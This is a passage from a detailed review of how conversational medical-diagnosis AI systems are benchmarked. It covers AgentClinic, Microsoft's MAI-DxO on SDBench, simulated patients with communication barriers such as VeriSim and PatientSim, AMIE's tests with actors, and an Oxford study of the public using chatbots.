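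In the 2024 preprint, Schmidgall and colleagues report that accuracy on MedQA problems can fall to less than a tenth of its original level in this format. In CRAFT-MD, by comparison, GPT-4 kept about a third of its accuracy without the full text or the answer choices, and Mistral-v2-7b kept about a tenth. AgentClinic also asks for a diagnosis in free text, so its drop combines the effect of having to ask for information with the effect of losing the answer choices. Separating the two effects requires a design like CRAFT-MD's, which changes one of them at a time.

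AgentClinic also limits the length of a conversation, normally to 20 turns. In an experiment in the preprint, GPT-4 diagnosed 52% of cases correctly with 20 turns, 38% with 15 and 25% with 10. Accuracy fell partly because the model ran out of turns before naming a diagnosis. Accuracy was also lower with more than 20 turns, at 48% with 25 and 43% with 30. This decline could be partly due to chance, but older models did often get worse as their input grew longer.

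The turn limit therefore affects the score. A system that asks one question per turn can ask fewer questions before reaching the limit than one that asks three, though a patient may find single questions easier to answer.

The same researchers instructed some of the models to act with biases. A model might play a patient who had read about their symptoms online and concluded they had cancer, or a doctor who was swayed by a recent case or distrusted patients of a certain background. In an early version of the preprint, the researchers reported that such biases lowered diagnostic accuracy, and that simulated patients with biases were less willing to follow the advice or come back. The experiment shows that a conversation can go wrong even when the case stays the same. But because the researchers chose the biases themselves, it does not measure how common or strong they are among real patients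 and doctors. Other researchers have varied the simulated patient's manner in more detail.

The choice of helper models can also affect the score. In the February 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, played the patient, supplied the test results and graded the diagnoses. Another team may use stronger models in these roles, so AgentClinic scores from different papers may not be strictly comparable.

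### A gatekeeper in place of a patient

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. The panel chooses whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis, and considers the cost of each test. The cases come from hospital conferences published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, a series that earlier researchers used to test INTERNIST-I and o1-preview.

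*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, gives the system a short case summary that does not reveal the diagnosis. The system then sends questions and test orders to a gatekeeper, a language model that has the full text of the case. The gatekeeper returns the requested result if the case contains it and otherwise makes up a realistic one. When the system commits to a diagnosis, a judge model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

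Making up results for tests that aren't in the published case hides which tests the patient's doctors ordered. A published case mostly contains the tests that those doctors thought worth doing. If the gatekeeper answered "not available" to every other request, the system could work out which tests they were, and so which diseases the doctors suspected.

Inventing results also has a drawback, because a model that has been given the full case is likely to invent results that fit the diagnosis. If the written case of the woman with gallbladder disease had no white blood cell count, a gatekeeper would probably supply a raised one, which is usual with inflammation, but some real patients with the disease have a normal count. The more results the gatekeeper invents, the more the patient may resemble a textbook description.

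EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 conference cases. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and online references. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. The 83% replaces an earlier 85.5%, which Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* reported in 2025 for MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's o3.

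The comparison with physicians depends heavily on what they were allowed to use. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the United States and Britain worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. In the *Science* study, reference materials closed 14 points of the 61-point gap. Specialists might have closed more of it, but the study compared the system only with individual generalists. A hospital would not normally leave a case from these conferences to one generalist. The 83% and 36% are evidence that MAI-DxO outperforms a generalist working alone on hard written cases. That is impressive, but it does not show that AI outperforms doctors in general.

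The gap was smaller on the emergency cases (33 points instead of 47), as one would expect if generalists do better on illnesses they see regularly. These cases are also closer to ordinary hospital work, but they come from de-identified records that resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write after the diagnosis is known.

Contamination may also give the system an advantage, because the journal cases, though recent, are published, and its language model may have been trained on them. Nori and colleagues set aside some of the cases for developing systems and report results only on the rest. This keeps developers from tuning a system to the reported cases, but it doesn't rule out contamination.

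In *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026), Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, criticised multiple-choice tests by saying, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary." SDBench withholds that summary from the system, but its gatekeeper still has the whole case, interprets every request correctly and returns well-organised findings. The gatekeeper is closer to an unusually helpful hospital computer than to a patient, so the test mainly measures whether a system can choose what to request next.

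SDBench also adds up the estimated cost of the tests a system orders. A system that orders every available scan might find more diagnoses, but no hospital could work that way. In *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Ferber and colleagues (2026) argue that tests should assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final answer. A cheaper version of MAI-DxO scored 81% on the conference cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. Most of MAI-DxO's accuracy therefore did not depend on expensive testing, at least at the benchmark's prices. Microsoft plans to study how MAI-DxO performs with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

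### A commercial chatbot on 400 vignettes

Companies can use these tests to evaluate a product. *A Scalable Approach to Benchmarking the In-Conversation Differential Diagnostic Accuracy of a Health AI* (Bhatt, Ayyagari and Mishra, 2024) tested August, a health chatbot, on 400 vignettes from 14 specialties, with language models playing the patients. August put the correct diagnosis first in 327 cases (81.8%) and among its top two in 85.0% of cases.

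GPT-4 scored 26.4% in CRAFT-MD, also in conversation with a simulated patient and without answer choices. The tests differed as well as the systems, so the 55-point difference can't be attributed to the systems alone. Many of CRAFT-MD's cases were exam questions that lacked enough detail for a precise diagnosis without the choices, whereas August's evaluators used vignettes validated for testing diagnosis. The patient models and graders also differed.

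August's two scores suggest that the cases it was tested on were fairly clear-cut. Allowing a second diagnosis added only 13 correct cases. If many patients had had two almost equally likely diseases, the second diagnosis would probably have added more.

The evaluation compared August with conventional symptom checkers, which needed an average of 29 questions to August's 16. This is useful to someone choosing between those products. It doesn't show whether August beats the general-purpose language models that many people already use, or how much having to ask for information lowers August's score. Measuring that drop would require its score on the full text of the same vignettes. With 400 cases, the 95% confidence interval for August's score is about 78% to 86%, but it applies only to vignettes like these.

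### Which results are out of date

The four models in the CRAFT-MD table date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are not a sound basis for judging current systems. Claude 3.5, which did best in most of the AgentClinic preprint's settings, is from 2024, and o3, which Microsoft used to reach 85.5%, is from 2025. The most recent results described here are MAI-DxO's, from October 2026, but they include no comparison between full cases and conversations.

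When they had to answer without choices, the twelve models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested in 2026 lost almost as much accuracy as GPT-4 had in CRAFT-MD. It is harder to estimate how much accuracy newer models lose when they have to question the patient. They may ask better questions and keep better track of long conversations, which would reduce the loss, but a higher score on written cases does not establish either improvement, as Mistral's update showed.

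The tests are still in use. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests for language models, includes AgentClinic with its 20-turn limit. Microsoft has released the code for SDBench, which runs GPT-5 by default and accepts other models. Researchers who obtain the journal's licence can therefore test a newer model on the same conference cases. To measure how much worse the model does when it has to ask for information, they would also need to test it on the full text of each case, with the diagnosis removed.

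## Experiments that change how the simulated patient talks

In an ordinary simulation, the patient remembers when the pain began, describes it clearly and answers every question. Many real patients don't, so several teams have built simulated patients who forget, ramble, panic or withhold information, and measured how much worse diagnostic systems do with them.

### Why simulated patients are so helpful

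The patient model has the whole case in its instructions, and its developers trained it to answer questions fully. In *ProMed* (2025), which trains language models to ask patients better questions, the default simulated patient answers from a complete list of facts. Nothing in this setup makes the patient forget a date or feel too embarrassed to mention alcohol. Designers have also had few real conversations to imitate. According to *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026), language models wrote most of the dialogue used to build earlier simulators.

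In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the same doctors' questions that human actors had answered in 21 practice consultations about breathing problems. The actors' replies averaged 12.9 words. Two models came close to that, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite averaged 41.3 words and Mixtral-8x7B 89.7. All ten models had a wider vocabulary than the actors, used fewer fillers and hesitations, and kept more closely to the question. Real patients may stray from the question even more than the actors did.

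A simulated patient that gives long, orderly replies can reveal findings the diagnosis system never asked about. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) had two psychology experts interview simulated psychiatric patients. When the patient model had only the raw case and an instruction to play the patient, the experts flagged excessive disclosure in 11 of 30 interviews and artificial expression in 12.

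Simulated patients with depression also recover too quickly. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) found that more than 40% of the people in their reference conversations stayed stuck on their problems throughout the first 16 turns, whereas simulated patients began to move on by about the third turn. Crowd workers and actors supplied the reference conversations, so the comparison is imperfect. Hoang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that over-cooperative simulated users can inflate a system's score.

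### Ways to make the patient harder to interview

These experiments usually add a persona, a short description of how the patient behaves, to the patient model's instructions. PatientSim (Kyung et al., 2025) combines 170 patient profiles from hospital records with 37 personas that vary in personality, language proficiency, memory and level of confusion. A patient with little English answers in short fragments, a distrustful one hesitates to share information, and a confused one goes off topic or contradicts himself.

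Other simulators control emotion or disclosure separately. *EmoPatient* (2026), built for training in palliative care, uses a second component, the Emotion Director, to steer the emotion in each reply. Each of its 20 patients has a neutral, a verbose and a distrustful version. Mohammadi and colleagues gave their simulated patients, called PsyCPG, a disclosure rule for every fact. The patient may volunteer the fact, mention it when the topic comes up, reveal it only if asked directly, or hold it back at first. The experts flagged excessive disclosure in 3 of 30 interviews with these patients, instead of 11.

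*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) reports that PatientSim's patients, whatever their persona, often described their current symptoms in enough detail for a diagnosis. Won, Kook and Jo therefore instructed the patient model to be vague about where a symptom is, what it feels like, when it started, how long it lasts, and what makes it better or worse. The woman with the gallbladder problem might then say only that her belly feels wrong, and the system would have to ask for the details.

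A language model told to be vague or confused may also invent facts. If the model playing the woman adds a pain in her leg, the system has to diagnose a patient whose symptoms no longer match the reference diagnosis. To prevent this, *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) added a checker that splits each reply into medical claims, compares them with the patient's record and a large medical vocabulary, and sends unsupported claims back for rewriting. Without a checker, the rate of invented facts was 24.2%. A simpler checker that used only instructions reduced it to 17.8%, and the full version reduced it to 6.7%.

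### Accuracy with forgetful, anxious and evasive patients

VeriSim can give a patient six kinds of communication barrier: poor memory, limited medical vocabulary, anxiety, rambling, reluctance to disclose, and a firm belief in a self-diagnosis. Each has five levels, from 0 (none) to 4 (extreme). A patient with level 1 memory problems forgets minor details, while one at level 3 mixes up the order of events or merges separate episodes.

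Mansouri and colleagues tested seven language models on 300 cases, some from a synthetic dataset and others from emergency department records. Each patient had either no barriers or two, with each barrier at level 1, 2 or 3. The published results combine those three levels.

| Model | Correct at level 0 | Correct at levels 1–3 | Drop in points | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
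| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 15.3 | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 16.6 | 35.3% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 79.2% | 63.1% | 16.1 | 36.0% |
| Meditron-70B | 78.4% | 62.8% | 15.6 | 35.2% |
| BioMistral-7B | 64.2% | 41.8% | 22.4 | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 21.6 | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 24.5 | 55.1% |

The barriers lowered every score but left the ranking unchanged, so testing on the easy patients would have been enough to identify the best of these seven models. The small models lost more than the large ones, and the gap between Qwen-2.5-72B and Mistral-7B grew from 26.5 points to 35.7. Extra training on medical text helped little, since BioMistral-7B lost almost as much as Mistral-7B. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may lose less.

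The size of the drop also depends on the starting point. At level 0, VeriSim's patients know exact dates and times and are instructed to say "epigastric pain" rather than "stomach ache". Few real patients talk like this. The simulated patients in CRAFT-MD, the test that compared full cases with conversations, used everyday language most of the time. The drop would probably be smaller if it were measured from a patient like that.

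Adding barriers made matters worse, but by less each time. One barrier cost Qwen-2.5-72B 9.7 points, two cost 15.3 and three cost 18.0.

Mansouri and colleagues attributed 43.6% of the wrong diagnoses to irrelevant replies that led the model towards the wrong disease. In another 38.2%, the model failed to clarify an everyday expression such as "sugar problems". In the remaining 18.2%, it settled on a diagnosis too soon.

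In one example, the simulated patient is a 21-year-old man with a new HIV infection who is very frightened and ashamed of his genital sores. When the model asks about sores, he describes the ones in his mouth, hints that there are others, and asks to change the subject. The model doesn't return to the sores and diagnoses glandular fever. A careful doctor would have followed up the hint, so this is a real weakness in the model's questioning.

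In another example, a 54-year-old woman with chest pain is having a panic attack but insists that the problem is her heart. The model orders heart tests and mentions severe anxiety as another possibility. The researchers count this as a wrong diagnosis, but it is harder to call a failure because many doctors would order the same tests. The patient's manner evidently influenced the conversation, though the model's response may still have been the safe one.

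### One system with three simulators

If the choice of simulator made little difference, a system would score about the same with each of them. In *MOBAYES*, Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026) tested their system with three published simulators. In MoBayes, a language model only phrases the questions and interprets the answers. A separate statistical program keeps a probability for each disease, updates it after every answer, and chooses the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

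They also tested rival systems, nearly all running on the same small language model, GPT-5.4-nano. Each percentage below is top-1 accuracy on 100 cases.

| System | PatientSim, synthetic cases | MEDDxAgent's simulator, synthetic cases | AgentClinic's patient, exam cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoBayes | 82% | 81% | 70% |
| Model told to reason step by step | 52% | 41% | 71% |
| MEDDxAgent | 45% | 56% | 71% |
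| AgentClinic's own doctor | 27% | 28% | 66% |

MoBayes's lead of at least 25 points over these rivals disappears in the last column. The cases changed along with the simulator, so this is weaker evidence that the simulator matters than it may seem. The synthetic cases come from DDXPlus, a computer-generated dataset covering 49 diseases, and MoBayes took its probabilities from about a million other patients in the same dataset. It had no such records for the exam cases, so a language model estimated the probabilities. Any of these differences could explain why MoBayes's accuracy fell by 12 points.

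The two columns of synthetic cases are easier to compare, although they use different samples of patients. MoBayes scored almost the same in both. The model that reasoned step by step scored 7 points higher than MEDDxAgent with PatientSim but 15 points lower with MEDDxAgent's own simulator. With 100 cases per column, chance could explain some of this reversal.

A separate experiment by Kesmen and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of how the patient talks. It compared MoBayes with GPT-5.4-nano working alone on 50 synthetic cases, using five patient personas based on PatientSim's. Both systems could decline to give a diagnosis. If every refusal counts as a miss, the published figures imply that GPT-5.4-nano was right in 50% of cases with the plain, cooperative patient and in 24% to 36% with the other four. MoBayes was right in 78% with the plain patient and in 68% to 84% with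 the others.

GPT-5.4-nano lost much of its accuracy because it declined to answer. With the distrustful patient, it gave a diagnosis in only 18 of the 50 cases, but 16 of those diagnoses were correct. Counting only the cases it answered would make it seem that distrust had improved its accuracy. Declining can be the right decision if the case is unclear and the patient is then referred to a doctor, but a system that refers nearly two thirds of its patients saves little work.

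MoBayes did best with the distrustful patient, at 84%. The difference from the plain patient is three cases and may be due to chance, but the lack of any drop is still surprising. One possible reason is that MoBayes asks about one finding at a time, and the patient model is told to answer faithfully about every finding in its profile. Distrust would then make the replies shorter but not less informative. A real patient who distrusts a chatbot, however, may lie to it or end the conversation.

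Simulator errors may also have lowered MoBayes's score. Kesmen and colleagues examined 83 wrong diagnoses by versions of MoBayes with six different language models. In 41 of them, the system had recorded more than two findings that the patient didn't have. The patient model may have invented these findings, or the model that interprets the answers may have misread them.

### From looking real to predicting real performance

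The simulators described so far are based largely on their designers' ideas of how difficult patients behave. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, started instead from 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. The patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion. The researchers then built a simulator that models clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately, so they could keep an illness the same while changing how the patient talks about it.

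Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time. If half the conversations were real, guessing would have given 50%. Four language models then judged urgency in a test that used five personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians. Communication style could significantly change the models' urgency ratings. The experiment tested triage, so the effect on diagnosis could be larger or smaller.

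A system may not do as well with real patients as with simulated ones, even when readers can't tell the two apart. Readers see only what the patient wrote, so they can't notice what the patient left out. Suppose the real gallbladder patient has a fever but never mentions it, while the simulated one does. Both conversations read naturally, but the simulated case is easier to diagnose. In the earlier invented example, a difference in how often patients revealed the key finding changed a system's accuracy by 21 points, and none of those conversations would have to look artificial.

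Readers who judge conversations one at a time can also miss an unrealistic mixture of patients. If half of simulated patients ramble but only a tenth of real ones do, each conversation may still be convincing. Hoang and colleagues compared groups of conversations and found that simulated patients with depression varied less than the people in the reference set.

Expert ratings of realism are another common standard. They can help identify behaviour that a clinician would find odd, but more accurate simulations don't necessarily score higher. A physician and a nurse gave VeriSim's conversations an average of 4.05 out of 5. The version without a checker scored slightly higher, at 4.18, even though it invented facts more than three times as often.

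Experts may also disagree about what is realistic. Won and colleagues showed three physicians 41 dialogues, each with two possible final replies, one from PatientSim and one from their vaguer version. The physicians preferred the vaguer reply in 46.3% of cases and the original in 24.4%, and found the two comparable in 29.3%. However, they agreed with one another only about as often as would be expected by chance. They commented that vagueness made the dialogue feel authentic. That supports the idea behind the vaguer version, but a preference between single replies doesn't show how either version would affect a system's accuracy.

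A more realistic simulated patient can be easier to diagnose. Psychology experts rated PsyCPG's patients 4.50 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 3.47 for patients played from the raw case. They also reached the intended diagnosis in 29 of 30 interviews with PsyCPG's patients, compared with 24 of 30 with the others. The model that wrote the PsyCPG profiles had access to the diagnosis and its official criteria, so it may have added clues that made the diagnosis easier. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and note that the ratings don't establish that the simulated patients are equivalent to real ones.

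To predict accuracy in a clinic, a simulator must produce results that agree with those from real patients. To test this, researchers would run several systems with simulated patients and with real patients who have similar illnesses, then compare the systems' accuracy, their ranking, and how often each one obtained the key findings. VeriSim, the vaguer PatientSim and the MoBayes experiments include no such comparison, so they can't show whether a 15-point drop in accuracy with difficult simulated patients means a drop of 5, 15 or 30 points with real ones.

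Mohammadi and colleagues tested two diagnosis systems on both simulated patients and people. Each system interviewed the patient and then worked out a diagnosis from the transcript. The simpler one had only basic instructions, while the other, PsyCIDRA, also had a notepad, reference material and guidance on how to reason. PsyCIDRA did better in both settings. It put the right diagnosis first in 60.5% of 81 simulated cases, compared with 51.9% for the simpler system. In interviews with 101 adult volunteers, it agreed with psychologists on whether to propose a diagnosis in 79.6% of its cases, compared with 65.4% for the simpler system.

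The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The two experiments measured different things, and with about 50 volunteers per system, the 14-point difference could be due to chance. The psychologists also worked only from the transcripts. If a system never asked about a symptom, they didn't learn of it either, so the reference diagnosis could share the system's mistake. A University of Oxford team has compared simulated users with human participants more directly, though the participants were playing assigned patient roles.

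### The case for stress tests

Difficult simulated patients can be useful even if they don't match any real population. The case of the man with HIV showed that a model may drop a subject when a patient becomes embarrassed. A developer can fix that without knowing how many patients are embarrassed, which matters only for predicting how often the mistake will happen.

A stress test can also settle some choices without this information. Let s be the share of patients who communicate like VeriSim's difficult patients, and suppose the rest communicate like its level 0 patients. Then

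accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B = 84.5% − 15.3 × s percentage points

accuracy of Mistral-7B = 58.0% − 24.5 × s percentage points

Qwen-2.5-72B is the more accurate of the two models whatever the share of difficult patients, s. Its accuracy is 81.4% if a fifth of patients are difficult and 72.3% if four fifths are. We therefore need to know s to state either model's accuracy, though not to choose between them. These figures assume that real difficult patients would reduce the models' accuracy as much as the simulated ones do.

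A system can score low in a stress test even if it asks good questions, because the simulated patient may never reveal the decisive symptom, however tactfully anyone asks. VeriSim's experiment tested only language models, so it doesn't show how much of the lost accuracy a good doctor would have recovered. Having doctors interview the same simulated patients would distinguish poor questioning from cases that no interviewer could solve.

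Mansouri and colleagues suggest also using VeriSim's conversations to train models. This could make systems better with difficult patients, but the same simulator would then be a poor test of the improvement, because a model can learn patterns specific to the simulator. VeriSim also has no settings for some habits of real patients, such as asking their own questions or opening up gradually as they come to trust the interviewer.

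## Tests in which people play the patient

A person playing a patient can misread a question, forget a detail or change the subject without being programmed to. Researchers have tested AI systems with trained actors who follow a script and with members of the public who read about an illness and act as if they had it. The systems have scored well with actors but helped members of the public much less, though the two kinds of study measure different things.

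### AMIE in a medical school examination

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, compared Google's AMIE with primary care physicians in a version of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which medical schools use to test practical skills. According to the paper's supplement, students move through a series of timed stations, often 8 to 12. At each station, an actor plays a patient with particular symptoms, and an examiner marks the student against a checklist.

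The AMIE study used 159 scenarios, 75 from India, 70 from Canada and 14 from Britain. Each came with a reference diagnosis and a set of acceptable alternatives. For each scenario, an actor had two text-chat consultations of up to 20 minutes, one with AMIE and the other with one of 20 physicians, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE and the physician then each wrote a ranked list of three to ten diagnoses. Three specialists judged every list, and a diagnosis counted as correct if most of them considered it the same as the reference diagnosis or closely related to it.

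AMIE was more accurate than the physicians at every list length from one to ten. The paper plots the accuracies as curves and gives P values of 0.0017 for the gap in top-1 accuracy and 0.0002 for the gap in top-3 accuracy. A P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if AMIE and the physicians were equally accurate. These values are strong evidence of a real difference on scenarios like these, but they don't measure its size.

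The physicians listed 5.4 diagnoses on average and AMIE listed ten, which helps AMIE's top-k accuracy when k is large. The longer lists don't explain its lead, however. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI*, the published exchange with the journal's referees, reports that AMIE stayed ahead when the researchers cut its lists to the length of the physicians'.

AMIE's lead is less certain when only the first diagnosis on each list counts. When a language model, rather than the specialists, graded the lists, AMIE's advantage was statistically significant only for lists of four or more diagnoses, and the P value for top-1 accuracy was 0.14. The specialists are probably the better judges, since the language model agreed with them only moderately on which diagnoses matched.

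### Whether text chat held the physicians back

Tu and colleagues warn that the chat format may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Doctors who see patients remotely usually do so by telephone or video, and use text for matters such as repeat prescriptions and test results. In a chat they can't hear a patient's breathing or see her wince. The physicians had two practice sessions, whereas AMIE had trained on thousands of simulated chats.

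When the researchers gave AMIE transcripts of the physicians' conversations, it diagnosed about as well as it had from its own. The physicians had evidently gathered about as much useful information as AMIE but were worse at turning it into a diagnosis. This limits how much of their lower accuracy the unfamiliar text format can explain, though the format may still have hurt them, for instance by making them type when they would normally be thinking. They might also have learned more by voice than either they or AMIE did by text.

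Both AMIE and the physicians had obtained enough information for an accurate list of possible diagnoses within the first ten turns. They may have been equally good at asking questions, or the actors playing the patients may have told every interviewer what mattered, in which case the test could hardly have distinguished a good interviewer from a poor one.

### How actors differ from patients

The actors were medical students, junior doctors and nurse practitioners, who know which details a diagnosis depends on. In one sample consultation, an actor plays a 45-year-old woman with chest pain. AMIE asks what the pain feels like. She describes pressure and a heavy weight, and says the pain spread to her upper stomach and down her left arm and wore off after about 20 minutes. Her answer to this one question includes most of a textbook description of angina, the pain caused when too little blood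 reaches the heart muscle. According to the supplement, the actors may have described symptoms with more structure and clinical detail than patients usually do.

Two performances of the same script are not identical. When AMIE asked this woman about her medical history, she mentioned gallstones found five years earlier. When the physician asked what medical conditions she had, she talked about her vitamins. Gallbladder disease was one of the plausible alternative diagnoses in the scenario, so AMIE and the physician had different evidence to consider, though both still ranked a heart problem first.

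The case mix also differed from a clinic's. One referee objected that well over 80% of the work of assessing new symptoms in primary care is ruling out disease, while nearly every scenario described someone with a disease. The researchers added ten scenarios, most of them without disease, such as constipation that had already cleared up, which brought the patients without disease to about 12 of 159 (8%). AMIE seemed to do better than the physicians on the new scenarios too, but ten are too few to be sure. A system that diagnosed a disease in every patient would lose few points on this test but would alarm many healthy people in a clinic.

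The same referee asked about patients who have trouble writing messages or giving a clear history. In response, the researchers tested AMIE on simulated patients with seven personalities, including angry, chatty and anxious ones. AMIE stayed accurate with most of them, but its accuracy fell noticeably with simulated patients who had poor English.

### Actors with images and video

Later studies tested AMIE on more than typed text. In *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), actors uploaded skin photos, ECGs (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) and clinical documents during the chat. The photos and ECGs came from public datasets, and clinical partners invented the documents. An actor could therefore upload a photo of a real person's rash but describe it from a scripted history. Because the datasets are public, AMIE's training data may also have included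 the photos and ECGs.

Brodeur and colleagues, who later tested AMIE with clinic patients, describe its performance in the earlier actor studies as comparable to that of primary care physicians and in some respects better. Actors have also played patients who return for several visits. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* reports that, in 100 such cases, AMIE's overall plan at the first visit was appropriate 95% of the time, compared with 72% for 21 physicians. That study was mainly about treatment, so it adds little on diagnostic accuracy.

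*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, August 2026) is the most useful follow-up on the text chat problem. In this study, 15 actors played 100 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text, and once with one of ten physicians by video. The physicians could see and hear the patient but kept their own cameras off because AMIE had no face to show.

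AMIE put the reference diagnosis first in 91% of the video consultations and the physicians in 77%, a statistically significant difference. Top-3 accuracy was 98% for AMIE and 90% for the physicians, which was not significant. The physicians trailed on the first diagnosis even in a medium they knew, so text chat is unlikely to explain the whole gap in the earlier study. Comparing the two studies doesn't directly measure how much text chat handicapped the physicians, because the new study had different scenarios and physicians and a newer AMIE, built on Gemini 3 and 3.1 models. A pilot tested physicians by text, audio and video, but its 20 scenarios were too few to detect anything but a large difference.

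AMIE was about as accurate by text as by video, but video helped it observe and examine the patient. It scored higher than the physicians at guiding patients through a physical examination (72% to 39%). Nagda and colleagues suggest that the physicians were used to examining people in person and relied on questions instead. AMIE also made mistakes during examinations, and in one consultation it didn't notice that an actor had moved the left knee instead of the right.

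A top-3 accuracy of 98% means a better system could gain at most two cases, so these scenarios would be of little use for comparing strong systems. The physicians' score of 90% also suggests that most of the scenarios were fairly clear.

Using actors also limits which illnesses a test can include. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, note that the video study covered only conditions that people can act convincingly. Actors can't imitate jaundice, for example. In separate automated tests, which mostly involved recognising signs in short clips, AMIE scored 3% on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes that is hard to fake. Tests with actors may therefore leave out some of the signs that the system recognises worst.

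### Members of the public with a chatbot

The University of Oxford team mentioned earlier recruited ordinary people instead of actors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in Britain a description of an illness and asked them to imagine having it at home. The participants had no script, so they decided what to type, what to leave out and when to stop.

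Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including gallstones, pneumonia, a common cold and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions they would consider for the scenarios, and any condition on their combined list counted as relevant. The descriptions included details about lifestyle and medical history that didn't affect the diagnosis, so participants had to work out what was worth mentioning.

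The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before answering. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Participants completed up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice.

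### Three measurements with three results

The study's best-known figures, 94.9%, 66–73% and under 34.5%, are all percentages of cases in which a person or a system named at least one relevant condition. They differ in whether the person or the system had to name it and in what information was available.

The 94.9% is the models' average when they received the complete scenario and the two questions, with no participant involved. It measures whether a model can recognise a relevant condition in a finished description, much like the full-case format in CRAFT-MD.

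In 66–73% of the real conversations, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition at some point, working only from what the participant typed. Of the three figures, this is the closest to the accuracy of a diagnostic dialogue system, but it is more lenient than top-1 accuracy because a passing mention counts.

The last figure, under 34.5%, is the share of participants' final answers that named a relevant condition. A chatbot can suggest gallstones and still fail on this measure if the participant writes down indigestion.

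| Group | Model given the full scenario | Chatbot in conversation | Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42–0.54 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39–0.50 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34–0.43 |
| Usual sources | | | 0.55–0.67 |

The last column counts conditions instead of cases, so its figures are not percentages. Command R+ did worst with the full scenario and best in conversation, while its users named the fewest relevant conditions. The differences between the chatbots in conversation are small enough to be due to chance, but nothing in the table suggests that the best model on one measure is the best on another.

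Averaged over the three models, scores fell about 26 points from the full scenario to the conversation, and at least another 34 from the conversation to the final answer. The larger drop therefore came after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition.

Participants had trouble telling the chatbots' good suggestions from the bad ones. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. This was only slightly better than picking at random from the chatbots' suggestions, which would have made about 34% of their choices relevant.

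The first loss had several causes. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message left out some of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The woman with the inflamed gallbladder gave the location of her pain because the system asked.

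The questions also differed. The researchers had asked the models directly for relevant conditions, while participants could ask anything. Several asked mainly yes-or-no questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. A model may not mention a condition in reply to such a question even if it would have listed it when asked for a diagnosis. Some of the 26-point loss may therefore come from the different questions rather than from missing symptoms.

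Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told the second to seek emergency care and the first to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues cite this as inconsistent advice for similar messages. But a sudden start is an important sign of this kind of bleeding, so the first participant had left out a key finding that a good interviewer would have asked about.

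The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants with a chatbot did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the group without one. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. The chatbots usually mentioned a relevant condition, but they gave these participants no measurable advantage over their usual sources.

### Simulated users on the same scenarios

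Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, using instructions adapted from earlier simulations of patients. GPT-4o received the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

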